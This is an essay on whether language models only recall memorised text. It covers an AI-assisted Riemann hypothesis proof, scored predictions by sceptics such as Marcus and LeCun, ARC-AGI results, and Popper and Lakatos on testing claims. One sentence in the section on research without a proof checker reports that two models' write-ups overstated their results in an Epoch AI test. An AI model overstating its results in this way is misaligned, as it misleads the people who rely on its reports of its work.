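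Claude's corpus could have included one unpublished human proof. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Masullo had shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. But Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, says the draft takes a completely different approach. So stored answers don't explain this result either. Nor does a nearest match, because the step that Stepanov's proof relies on doesn't exist for whole numbers. Shallow heuristics could have suggested parts of the argument but would not have made all of it valid. Since Alpöge chose the starting ideas, the proof is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can find alone.

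### A standard set in advance

In March 2026, the Fields Medallist Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a solution would require either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked before. He said this eight months before the proof, so he can't have chosen the standard to fit the result.

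The Algorithmic Bridge quotes a version of the remark that mentions only the new type of mathematics, and says Claude doesn't seem to have invented one. That may be right. When the proof came out, James Maynard of Oxford said it was too early to tell how much of it was deep new theory and how much was existing technique. But Tao also allowed for a new connection, and the proof comes closer to providing that. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes how Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the core argument in 15 steps, which link the distribution of primes to elliptic curves and theta functions. Using theta lifts in place of Stepanov's repeated zeros looks like the sort of connection Tao had in mind, if specialists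 confirm that nobody had made it before.

However, Alpöge says he chose which ideas to combine, so he and Claude met the standard together. AI may also have helped with the starting point, because his timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov determinants.

Tao himself said afterwards, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). His complaint is about how much people have learned from the proof, and it could be true even if the proof were full of new ideas but unreadable. It may become less true as people work through the shorter version.

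### Old techniques in new combinations

A sceptic can accept all of these results and reply that the models recombined published techniques. There is good evidence for this, and memory clearly contributed a lot. Alon and colleagues trace the crucial ideas of the unit distance proof to earlier work by several number theorists, and Melanie Matchett Wood complains that the model's paper did not properly cite it. Bloom thinks people missed the counterexample because finding it required someone who seriously tried to disprove the conjecture, was willing to spend a long time on other number systems, and knew the relevant theory well, which is an unlikely combination. A model trained on most of the literature has an obvious advantage in knowing the theory.

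But much human mathematics also recombines known techniques. Hendrik Lenstra, for example, constructed error-correcting codes from the same kind of infinite sequence of number systems, which he had not invented. What recombination requires depends on the size of the pieces, as it does with Bender's reply that models remix their training text. Combining phrases requires only a sense of what sounds right, but combining theorems requires working out whether each one's conditions hold in the new setting. The model had to find number systems with enough useful primes while keeping another quantity, the discriminant, small. Retrieval can explain how the model knew the theorems it used, but not why they worked in combination.

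A more modest version of the reply, that models can join known techniques but can't come up with a new concept, could turn out to be right. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture instead of proving it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. In *When machines do math* (The Indian Express, 2026), a mathematician writes that his assumption that language models could only retrieve information "has not aged well", but he still doubts that they can reliably make conceptual leaps. That doubt is reasonable, but it is about the limits of a system that reasons, so someone who holds it has given up most of the retrieval explanations.

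Eugenia Cheng objects on different grounds. According to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, she compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, an achievement that has nothing to do with mountaineering. If she means that mathematics is by definition something people do, no proof could count against her claim.

### Guessing and checking

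Before he saw the unit distance proof, Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying lots of things until it got lucky, though he did not claim that this had happened. That possibility suggests a second reply, that a model needs no mathematical ability if it can generate random arguments and have a checker reject the bad ones.

Suppose that each step of a proof offers ten options and only one of them leads anywhere. Choosing at random, a program will complete a two-step proof once in 100 tries and a 20-step proof once in 10^20. At a million tries per second, the second would take about three million years. More generally, if the generator chooses a useful step with probability p, a proof with n steps takes about (1/p)^n tries:

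| Steps | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^10 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 50 | 10^50 | 10^15 | 194 |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^30 | 38,000 |

The checker is equally good in every column, so the whole difference comes from the generator. To find a 1,000-step proof within a million tries, the generator has to get each step right about 98.6% of the time.

Real searches do not start again after every mistake. Lean stops and reports the first error it reaches, and a system can keep the intermediate results, or lemmas, that it has already proved. If someone divides a 100-step proof into 20 lemmas of five steps each, even random choice needs only about 20 × 10^5, or two million, tries instead of 10^100. But someone first has to think of the right 20 lemmas. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true but not that it is useful, and infinitely many true statements would not help with the proof. The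 generator therefore needs some ability to pick out statements worth proving, which is a large part of what people mean by mathematical ability.

The Jacobian counterexample is the best candidate for a result found by blind search, because it is short and easy to check. Multiplied out, it has 16 terms, while polynomials of the same degrees can have up to 239. There are more than 10^46 ways to choose 16 of those terms and give each a whole-number coefficient between −12 and 12. A computer testing a billion billion candidates per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36. There are infinitely many counterexamples, so a search wouldn't have to find this particular one. Even so, Tao considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it (*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, 2026).

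A better version of the reply is that the model searches through ideas instead of individual steps. Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof as roughly 2^k + t, where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, and t is the time the expert then needs. The hint "look for a counterexample" might be a single bit. Twenty bits of hints would take about a million guesses, which is feasible, and Gowers suspects that the unit distance proof needs fairly few bits. This may well be close to what happened. Shankar reports that the model ran quickly through a vast range of ideas and then, once it reached the crucial one, worked towards the proof methodically. But the formula assumes an expert who can turn a hint into a proof, so a model that makes up for a lack of inspiration by trying many ideas still has to be able to do the mathematics.

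### Research without a proof checker

Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show how often AI has produced incorrect proofs. Results outside mathematics are also less impressive.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5, the model that produced the Jacobian counterexample, achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

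If models only retrieve published methods, they should fail in this way, since there was none to retrieve. They should also do better with prior knowledge of the method, and two newer models that had it did. But newer models tend to be better at most things, so that knowledge may not be the reason, and even these two did not fully solve the task. Most human researchers would also fail to match a particular team's best idea on a fixed budget, so the 15% would be easier to interpret alongside a score for people given the same task.

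Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose answers were unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few for a general conclusion. The agents could evidently do unfamiliar technical work, which stored answers cannot explain, but they failed to turn it into research that specialists would accept. In mathematics, a model can be given a precise statement to prove, and a checker can verify the proof. In open-ended research, the model also has to judge which experiments are worth running and what their results show, and no program can check those judgments.

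## How have specific predictions of failure turned out?

Sceptics have sometimes named a task they expected language models to fail, and several of these predictions can now be checked. The most quotable ones were soon proved wrong, while less striking ones, such as the prediction that models would keep making things up, have held up much better.

### "Three plus five equals"

Bender and Koller tried out GPT-2 in the appendices to their 2020 paper, the source of the octopus argument. They gave it the islander's plea for help against a bear and had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

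This prediction was out of date before they presented the paper in July 2020. In May, OpenAI had announced GPT-3, a pure language model, trained only to predict text. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, the largest version added two-digit numbers almost perfectly. It could also do some three-digit arithmetic. OpenAI searched the training corpus for the three-digit problems it had used in testing and found fewer than 1% of them.

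The prediction was a strange one for a sceptic to make, because anyone who thinks that models retrieve their answers should have expected them to pass. Even an n-gram table that uses only the previous four words can complete "Three plus five equals" if its corpus contains the answer. A better prediction would have been that models do worse on sums that are rare in the corpus, and there is some evidence for this. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) examined three sizes of model from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its training data. The models did better at arithmetic when the numbers in a problem were common in the corpus. A model with a perfect procedure for arithmetic would be unlikely to show this pattern, but one with an unreliable procedure that works best on familiar numbers would.

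### Which of the other claims have failed?

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in an online discussion that Bender and Koller had made many testable claims in their paper and that nearly all had turned out false. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also thinks the paper is wrong, replied that only the claim about three plus five has clearly failed.

Greenblatt and Branwen disagree about the octopus partly because they read the story differently. Greenblatt thinks the octopus overheard little besides trivial notes. If so, a chatbot that gives good advice about coconut catapults doesn't refute the prediction, because it has read far more than the octopus had. Branwen points out that the islanders talk about many things, and that small talk is only the part where Bender and Koller expect the octopus to succeed. He is right about the text, but Greenblatt's objection still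 applies to the bear, because every chatbot has read about bears and the octopus had never come across one.

Branwen also objects that the plea in that example has no correct answer. People in North America are generally told to fight back against a black bear and play dead with a grizzly, and he says models give the right advice once the question names the species. I would not call the question hopeless, since a good adviser could ask what kind of bear it is, but Bender and Koller never specified what would count as a good reply.

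The paper's other two examples remain mostly untested. One is a model trained on Java code without any information about what the programs return. Greenblatt thinks it would probably fail to predict outputs, and finds this uninteresting. Branwen wouldn't be surprised if it succeeded, but first wants to know whether the code can include comments, since they often give sample inputs and outputs. The other example is a model that has to count the dogs in a picture after training on text and images with nothing to connect them. Branwen cites systems that attach a camera or a robot to an existing language model, which he takes as evidence that the model had learned a good deal from text about how things look. But developers usually connect the two with captioned images or similar data, which the model in the example doesn't get. Greenblatt seems right that nobody has refuted the prediction that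 it would fail.

The claim is about "pure" language models, so GPT-3's successes are relevant to it. Later chatbots have had other training besides predicting text, so their successes strictly aren't. A sceptic could also exclude GPT-3 because its corpus contained worked sums, but then no model trained on ordinary web text would be pure, and the claim would be about a system that nobody builds.

### The grape juice and the bathing suit

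In August 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis compiled a much larger set of examples. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so an acquaintance, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit is stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer decides to wear a bathing suit to court.

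Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 results. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, but warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled well without recording them. The list also contains near-duplicates. The results show that GPT-3 made mistakes that hardly any adult would make, but they don't measure how often it did so.

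Two years later, in *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander reran some of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven right out of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He also tried similar prompts of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand. Alexander thought the wording caused some of the remaining errors. For example, the model failed to give the location of keys someone had left in a pub, but got it right when he rephrased the prompt as a question.

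In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reports a flaw that Davis found in this method. Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he couldn't see whether the new one had got worse at others. Retesting only the failures can also make an unchanged model look better. Suppose that GPT-3 gets each prompt of this kind right 45% of the time, which is about its success rate on the 157, and that luck decides which ones. Anyone who reruns only the failures will then see about 45% of them "fixed" with no change in the model. An unimproved model would get at least four of Alexander's six right about a quarter of the time. When Davis reran the full set, he found a smaller improvement than Alexander had, and the new model got some prompts wrong that the old one had got right.

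According to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), GPT-4 answered all 15 of the prompts in Alexander's post correctly. With a 45% chance of getting each one right, that would happen about six times in a million, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Several readers suspected that the prompts were in GPT-4's training data by then. One of them said he had changed a couple of the examples and GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the web mostly paired these prompts with GPT-3's silly answers, so a model that copied its training data might well have repeated the mistakes. This argument is good but weaker than it looks, because Marcus and Davis had explained what was wrong with many of the answers and Alexander had printed some correct ones.

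### What Marcus predicted about GPT-4

Marcus accepted that the newer models got many of his examples right, but said the examples had never been the point. The underlying problem, he said, was a lack of "cognitive models of the world". That is difficult to check, but he also made a more testable prediction. He offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis could find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

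In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined to bet against Marcus because he expected Marcus to win. He was almost certainly right. GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld problems, and users soon caught it misidentifying the third word of a sentence. Marcus's prediction of failure therefore held for GPT-4, the model it was about, even though GPT-4 no longer failed on any of the examples Alexander had collected.

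The two men's real disagreement was over whether bigger models of the same kind would keep improving until such mistakes disappeared. Alexander gave this roughly even odds. He also put the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a model of the world. One child is a very small control group, but Marcus and Davis had used none.

Marcus objects to the strongest version of the view people attribute to him. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he complained that Alexander had him saying GPT's failures "prove" statistical AI is a dead end, a word he had never used. More recently, he has said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not solve reasoning or stop models from making things up. That claim has held up fairly well. Reasoning improved greatly once developers trained models on problems with checkable answers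 and let them write at length before answering, and neither of these is just more data. But Marcus had expected the remedy to be a hybrid with hand-built symbolic systems, and it mostly wasn't.

### An object on a table

On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*, 2022), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example that became better known than any of Marcus's. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun argued that no text explains this because it is so obvious, so a language model would never learn it, however powerful it became.

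OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and users soon got correct answers to the question. By then a transcript of LeCun's interview contained the answer, so his exact wording had become a poor test of his claim. But variations are easy to invent, and current models have little trouble with ones about a cup on a tray or a suitcase on a moving train.

LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down, but he wrongly assumed that a model can't learn what nobody has stated. People have written a great deal about spilled drinks, removal vans and dishes sliding about on ships, and a model can predict that text better if it has learned that things move with whatever they rest on. The models that identified "City 50337" as Paris also learned something their training text never stated.

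LeCun kept his general view. In a later interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, while a language model trains on about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. The child has taken in about 50 times as much data, which is a good reason to expect that children know things that text leaves out. The comparison doesn't identify those things, though LeCun tried to identify one with his table example.

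### ARC-AGI

One commenter on the GPT-4 results said that if some class of problems will always be hard for language models, someone should be able to build a test that they keep failing. François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, had published one in 2019. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid turning into another, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the test puzzles are not public. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes the aim as separating true learning from statistical parroting.

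People find the ARC puzzles fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that now runs the tests. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% in 2024, although OpenAI had used far more computation to train its models by then.

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. It had trained on the public puzzles but was scored on different ones. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Chollet called this a surprising and important jump that showed an ability, "never seen before in the GPT-family models", to adapt to new tasks. He wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating.

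Chollet and his colleagues still hold that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, is limited to memorised patterns and interpolation between them. They credit the change to models that reason before they answer. Base models still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. The claim about base models is narrower than the one people usually took from his test, and it is consistent with the result that refuted the broader one.

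The foundation, ARC Prize, has since released two harder tests:

| Test | Released | Early result | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | GPT-3: 0% | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | o3: about 3% | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | All leading models: below 1% | 100% (GPT-6.2) |

ARC-AGI-2 uses harder grid puzzles than ARC-AGI-1, and at least two members of the public had solved each one. In the spring of 2025, the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treated o3's score as evidence against human-level AI arriving very soon. About a year later, when ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the latest scores.

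ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in September, less than six months after the benchmark's release.

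The early failures did not last, though Astra's score depends on the set-up. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down between moves, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. It scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Critics of the higher score, including The Next Web in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, consider 62.7% the result that the test supports. The standard set-up is better for comparing companies' models, but the other seems fairer to me for comparing a model with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

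ARC Prize had predicted that even an AI that finished the games would need many more moves than a person, because it would have to explore more. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra had used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels, and that the expected gap was therefore absent. The foundation did not call Astra human-level AI, but it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that.

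Stored answers can't explain scores on games that are not public. Interpolation is still possible, because ARC Prize had published 25 sample games and OpenAI may have trained on many more like them. Some cheaper models from other companies are far from solving ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that its skill at grid puzzles doesn't carry over to games.

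### Where sceptics were right

Marcus and Davis wrote in 2020 that GPT-3's grasp of the world was so poor that "you can never really trust what it says". Models have improved enormously since then, but they still make things up. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%. The Next Web reports that the page showed 2% for part of the day before returning to 4.2%. If 4.2% were the chance of a fabrication in any one answer, someone who asked 20 questions would have a 58% chance of getting at least one. Few people would use a reference book with similar odds, though the real rate depends heavily on the questions.

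Sceptics also predicted that models would be unreliable in odd places. Loeber's *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4* found that GPT-4 got 95% of problems right when multiplying two numbers below 100, 30% when multiplying three, and eventually none as more numbers were added. Loeber used only 20 problems of each length, but the drop is large enough to show up in a sample that small. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted that models would do better on likely answers, and this also came true.

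In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus claims another kind of success, saying that LeCun, who once accused him of fighting a rearguard battle, now makes the same criticisms of language models that Marcus made in 2019. That shows Marcus was persuasive or early, but it isn't evidence about the models.

### Where optimists were wrong

Optimists have also long made wrong predictions. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. Alexander recalls that Douglas Hofstadter made the opposite mistake in 1979, when he expected that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to get bored with chess and prefer poetry, whereas the program that won in 1997 could not play checkers.

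In the 2023 discussion of GPT-4, one commenter predicted that GPT-5 would match an AI researcher and that GPT-6 would be better than almost all of them. The first prediction was wrong. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and stronger model than GPT-5, fell far short of the human-designed method in Epoch AI's test. Like some sceptics, the commenter added conditions after making his prediction. When someone offered to bet against him, he said he had meant models specially trained in AI design, and that the bet wouldn't count if nobody built them.

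The ARC-AGI-1 results are also evidence against the view that size alone would be enough. Over four years of larger models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, scores rose by only five percentage points.

### Keeping score

| Who, and the model at the time | Prediction | Outcome | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller, 2020 (GPT-2) | No pure language model can complete "Three plus five equals" | Wrong: GPT-3 could add | Bender still holds that models manipulate only form |
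| Bender and Koller, 2020 (GPT-2) | A learner that has never come across bears can't advise on fighting one | Untested: chatbots can advise, but they have read about bears | As above |
| LeCun, 2022 (GPT-3) | No text-trained model will learn that objects move with the table | Wrong | He still argues that most knowledge comes from observation |
| Marcus, 2022 (GPT-3) | A day will be enough to find many failures in GPT-4 | Almost certainly right | He now stresses that his claim was about scaling alone |
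| *Embers of Autoregression*, 2023 (GPT-4) | Models do better when the answer is likely text | Right, for o1-preview too | Its authors retested the newer model themselves |
| Forum commenter, 2023 (GPT-4) | GPT-5 will match an AI researcher | Wrong | He limited the forecast to specially trained models |
| ARC Prize, 2026 (before GPT-6) | AI will need more moves than people to finish new games | Wrong: Astra needed fewer | It reported the failure itself |

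A percentage calculated from this table would be misleading, because people tend to remember and share the predictions that failed in a funny way. "No language model will ever add three and five" makes a good joke in 2026, but few people repeat "GPT-4 will still make mistakes about physical objects", which came true. People also get details wrong when they retell the failures. Branwen first attributed the failed prompts to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which contains none, and misremembered the octopus as listening in on games of chess.

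Selection also favours the sceptics. Marcus and Davis threw out the prompts that AI Dungeon handled well, and people share screenshots of a chatbot's blunders more widely than its correct answers. Writing down a set of predictions beforehand and scoring every one avoids both problems. Alexander did this in 2022 with a list that runs to 2030. For example, he gave a 66% chance that some language model would by then make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. Marcus later agreed fixed terms for a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

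The table is also unfair to the people in it. Bender, Koller and LeCun look bad because they named a task that anyone could try. Many other sceptics said only that the models don't really understand, so no result could have counted as a failed prediction.

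## Why is it hard to test a hypothesis that places failure just beyond present success?

The claim that language models fail as soon as a problem goes beyond what they have memorised is hard to refute. Whenever a model solves a new problem, people who believe the claim can decide that the problem was within its memorised range after all, and expect the model to fail a little further on. The claim that no language model will ever complete "Three plus five equals" is much easier to refute, because one model that reliably gives the right answer is enough.

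Suppose the hypothesis is that a model solves only the problems that its stored examples cover. If someone defines the covered problems without looking at the results, for example as sums of numbers with up to five digits, then a model that reliably adds six-digit numbers refutes the hypothesis. But if they count a problem as covered because the model solved it, no result could refute the hypothesis.

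Mathematicians have faced the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes how Lakatos reconstructed the history of a conjecture that, for any solid with flat faces, corners minus edges plus faces makes 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. One way to save the conjecture is to declare that a picture frame is not a proper solid. Doing the same with every later counterexample eventually produces a theorem about all the solids for which the answer is 2. Mathematicians did better by finding a formula that accounts for the holes. Nobody has the equivalent for language models, which would be a rule for how accuracy falls as problems get further from the training data.

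### Refuted, or never at risk

In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Karl Popper (1957) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler immediately explained it with his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. When Popper asked why he was so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now count this case as part of that experience too.

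Popper was bothered that Adler's theory fitted everything. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save the child, since each could be said to feel inferior and need to prove that he dares to do it. Einstein's theory of gravity, on the other hand, implied that stars close to the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs that showed them in their usual places would have refuted it. Popper concluded that a confirmation should count only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that could easily have failed.

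People can easily read a chatbot's answers the way Adler read his cases. If they treat every right answer as evidence of how much the model has memorised and every wrong answer as evidence that it doesn't understand, no answer could count against their theory.

Popper criticised different theories for different reasons. He thought that Marx's theory of history had made testable predictions, which failed, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted the theory to fit. He thought Freud's and Adler's theories had never been testable. Sceptics about language models differ in a similar way. Bender and Koller's prediction about a sum and LeCun's about an object on a table were risky and turned out wrong, but making them was good scientific practice. Someone who says only that models don't really understand has made no prediction that could fail. Repeated failed predictions are a problem only if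 the person who made them remains just as confident in the general idea behind them.

Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory. He thought untestable ideas could still have value, since most scientific theories had grown out of myths. His criticism doesn't apply to Bender when she offers "stochastic parrot" as a description rather than a hypothesis, as long as nobody uses it to predict what models will do.

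### Blaming the other assumptions

It is hard to agree beforehand on what would refute a hypothesis because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out, no experiment tests a hypothesis by itself. A sceptic who thinks models retrieve their answers can predict that a model will fail a test only by also assuming that the answers are not in its training corpus. If the model passes, the retrieval hypothesis, the assumption or both must be wrong, but the result doesn't show which.

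Blaming the auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet should be, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also departed from the theory's predictions, they supposed there was another unknown planet and named it Vulcan, but it did not exist. Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's later explained the orbit.

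Sceptics often explain a model's success by contamination, much as astronomers explained irregularities in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury by proposing unknown planets. When models did well on the school problems in GSM8k, sceptics suspected that the problems had leaked into the training data. This could be tested because leaked problems would mean a lower score on new ones. Zhang and colleagues' newly written test gave some support to the suspicion for Microsoft's Phi models but none for GPT-4o, a difference nobody could have worked out in advance. Saying only that "it must have been in the training data somewhere" gives researchers nothing to test.

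W. V. O. Quine took Duhem's argument further, holding that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they give up enough of their other beliefs. Someone who is sure that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and sees none, can decide that they are hallucinating. Similarly, someone could insist that Levent Alpöge and Claude took their November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis from an unpublished human draft. The one known draft, Alessandro Masullo's, takes a different approach, but a sceptic could suppose that there was a second, unmentioned one. The only reason to believe in that second draft is to save the claim that the proof was copied. The introduction to Duhem's *Physical Theory and Experiment* summarises a reply to Quine's followers by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who thought that their thesis was either true but harmless or dramatic but false. A belief can always be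 rescued, but it doesn't follow that every rescue is as reasonable as accepting the result.

### When does a revision improve a theory?

Sceptics can fairly object that everyone revises theories, and that a scientist who dropped one at the first bad result would never get anywhere. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, agrees, arguing that every theory faces known counterexamples from the day someone proposes it. One of his cases is William Prout's idea that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine at 35.5, which seemed to refute the idea, and further purification didn't change the result. But the people who stuck with Prout were closer to the truth than the careful experimenters, because the chlorine was a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, which chemical methods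 could not separate.

Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories instead of a single one. A series is progressive if each new version predicts something that its predecessor and its rivals did not, and if some of those predictions come true. Newton's theory did this when Edmond Halley used it to predict the return of a comet. A series is degenerating if each new version only accommodates facts that are already known. Lakatos's example was again Marxism, whose followers explained every uprising in a socialist country only after it had happened.

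Some sceptical work on language models is progressive by this standard. *Embers of Autoregression* predicted that a model would decode a cipher better when the message was a likely sentence, which most people would not have guessed, and the effect appeared in GPT-4 and later in o1-preview. François Chollet's case is less clear. After o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1, he and his colleagues limited their claim to base models. That was a large concession, but the narrower claim still rules out a high score by a base model, and it had held up as of March 2026. However, it mostly extends a pattern everyone had already seen in base models.

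A critic might say that models can't add, then that they can add only sums they have seen, then that they can solve only familiar kinds of school problem, and finally that they prove new theorems only by recombining old techniques. Each claim is testable when the critic makes it, but each later claim replaces one that a model's success has refuted, and none leads to a discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on Lakatos's view, every theory in a series can be falsifiable while the series as a whole is not scientific. Using the word "memorised" throughout makes the series look like a single theory that has survived.

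Lakatos also thought that scientists should not abandon a refuted theory until they have a better one. This helps the sceptics, because "the model has learned a general procedure" is just as vague as "the model has memorised it" until someone specifies the procedure. Nanda and colleagues did so for a small network that adds numbers by converting them to rotations around a circle, but nobody can do so for most of what a chatbot does.

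### How easily could the claim have failed the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo sets a more demanding standard than Popper's for evidence from a single test. She holds that passing a test gives a claim good support only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. She calls such a test severe.

Gary Marcus's offer to find lots of failures in GPT-4 within a day was a real prediction, and he would almost certainly have been right. Even if GPT-4 had answered 95% of 500 hard prompts correctly, he and Ernest Davis would still have found 25 failures. The test was severe for the claim that GPT-4 makes mistakes, but not for the claim Marcus cared about more, that the model has no "cognitive models of the world", because a system with a decent but imperfect model of the world would also have produced plenty of failures.

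The rewritten school test was much more severe, at least for one claim. Suppose GPT-4o had got a tenth of its correct answers on the old problems purely from memory, and would have got those questions wrong if they had been new. Its score should then have dropped from 93.1% to about 84% on the 1,205 new problems. Chance alone moves a score on that many problems by about one percentage point either way, so its actual score of 92.9% would have been almost impossible. The test could easily have detected recall on that scale and found no sign of it, but it would not have detected a model that recalled one answer in 200.

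### Emeralds and a movable date

In 1955, Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" to show that evidence can support two incompatible predictions equally well. A thing is grue if someone first examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it until then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same emeralds therefore seem to support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although the second implies that emeralds first examined in 2030 or later will be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the riddle as related to Duhem's problem.

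We could similarly call a task "parrotable" if a model has passed it by today, or if a table of stored text could pass it. Every task that models have passed is then parrotable, and someone could take this as evidence that models pass only parrotable tasks. They could then predict that, from tomorrow, models will fail any task that isn't parrotable.

Goodman's word "grue" contains a fixed date, so anyone who believes that emeralds are grue can test the belief in 2030. In "parrotable", "today" means the day of the most recent test, so the definition changes each time a model passes something new, and the date that would settle the matter never comes. Goodman thought that people rightly prefer "green" because they have used it successfully in many past predictions. "Number of digits" has a similar record in research on arithmetic, but "beyond what it has memorised" does not, unless someone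 gives it a measure.

### What a run of successes is worth

The difference between a fixed boundary and a moving one can be quantified. Suppose a sceptic gives a model a 10% chance of solving any problem of a certain kind, and a rival gives it 60%. The model then solves three such problems. The probability of that outcome was 0.1³, or 0.001, under the sceptic's hypothesis and 0.6³, or 0.216, under the rival's, so the result favours the rival by 216 to 1. Even someone who initially thought the sceptic 20 times as likely to be right should now think the rival about 11 times as likely to be right.

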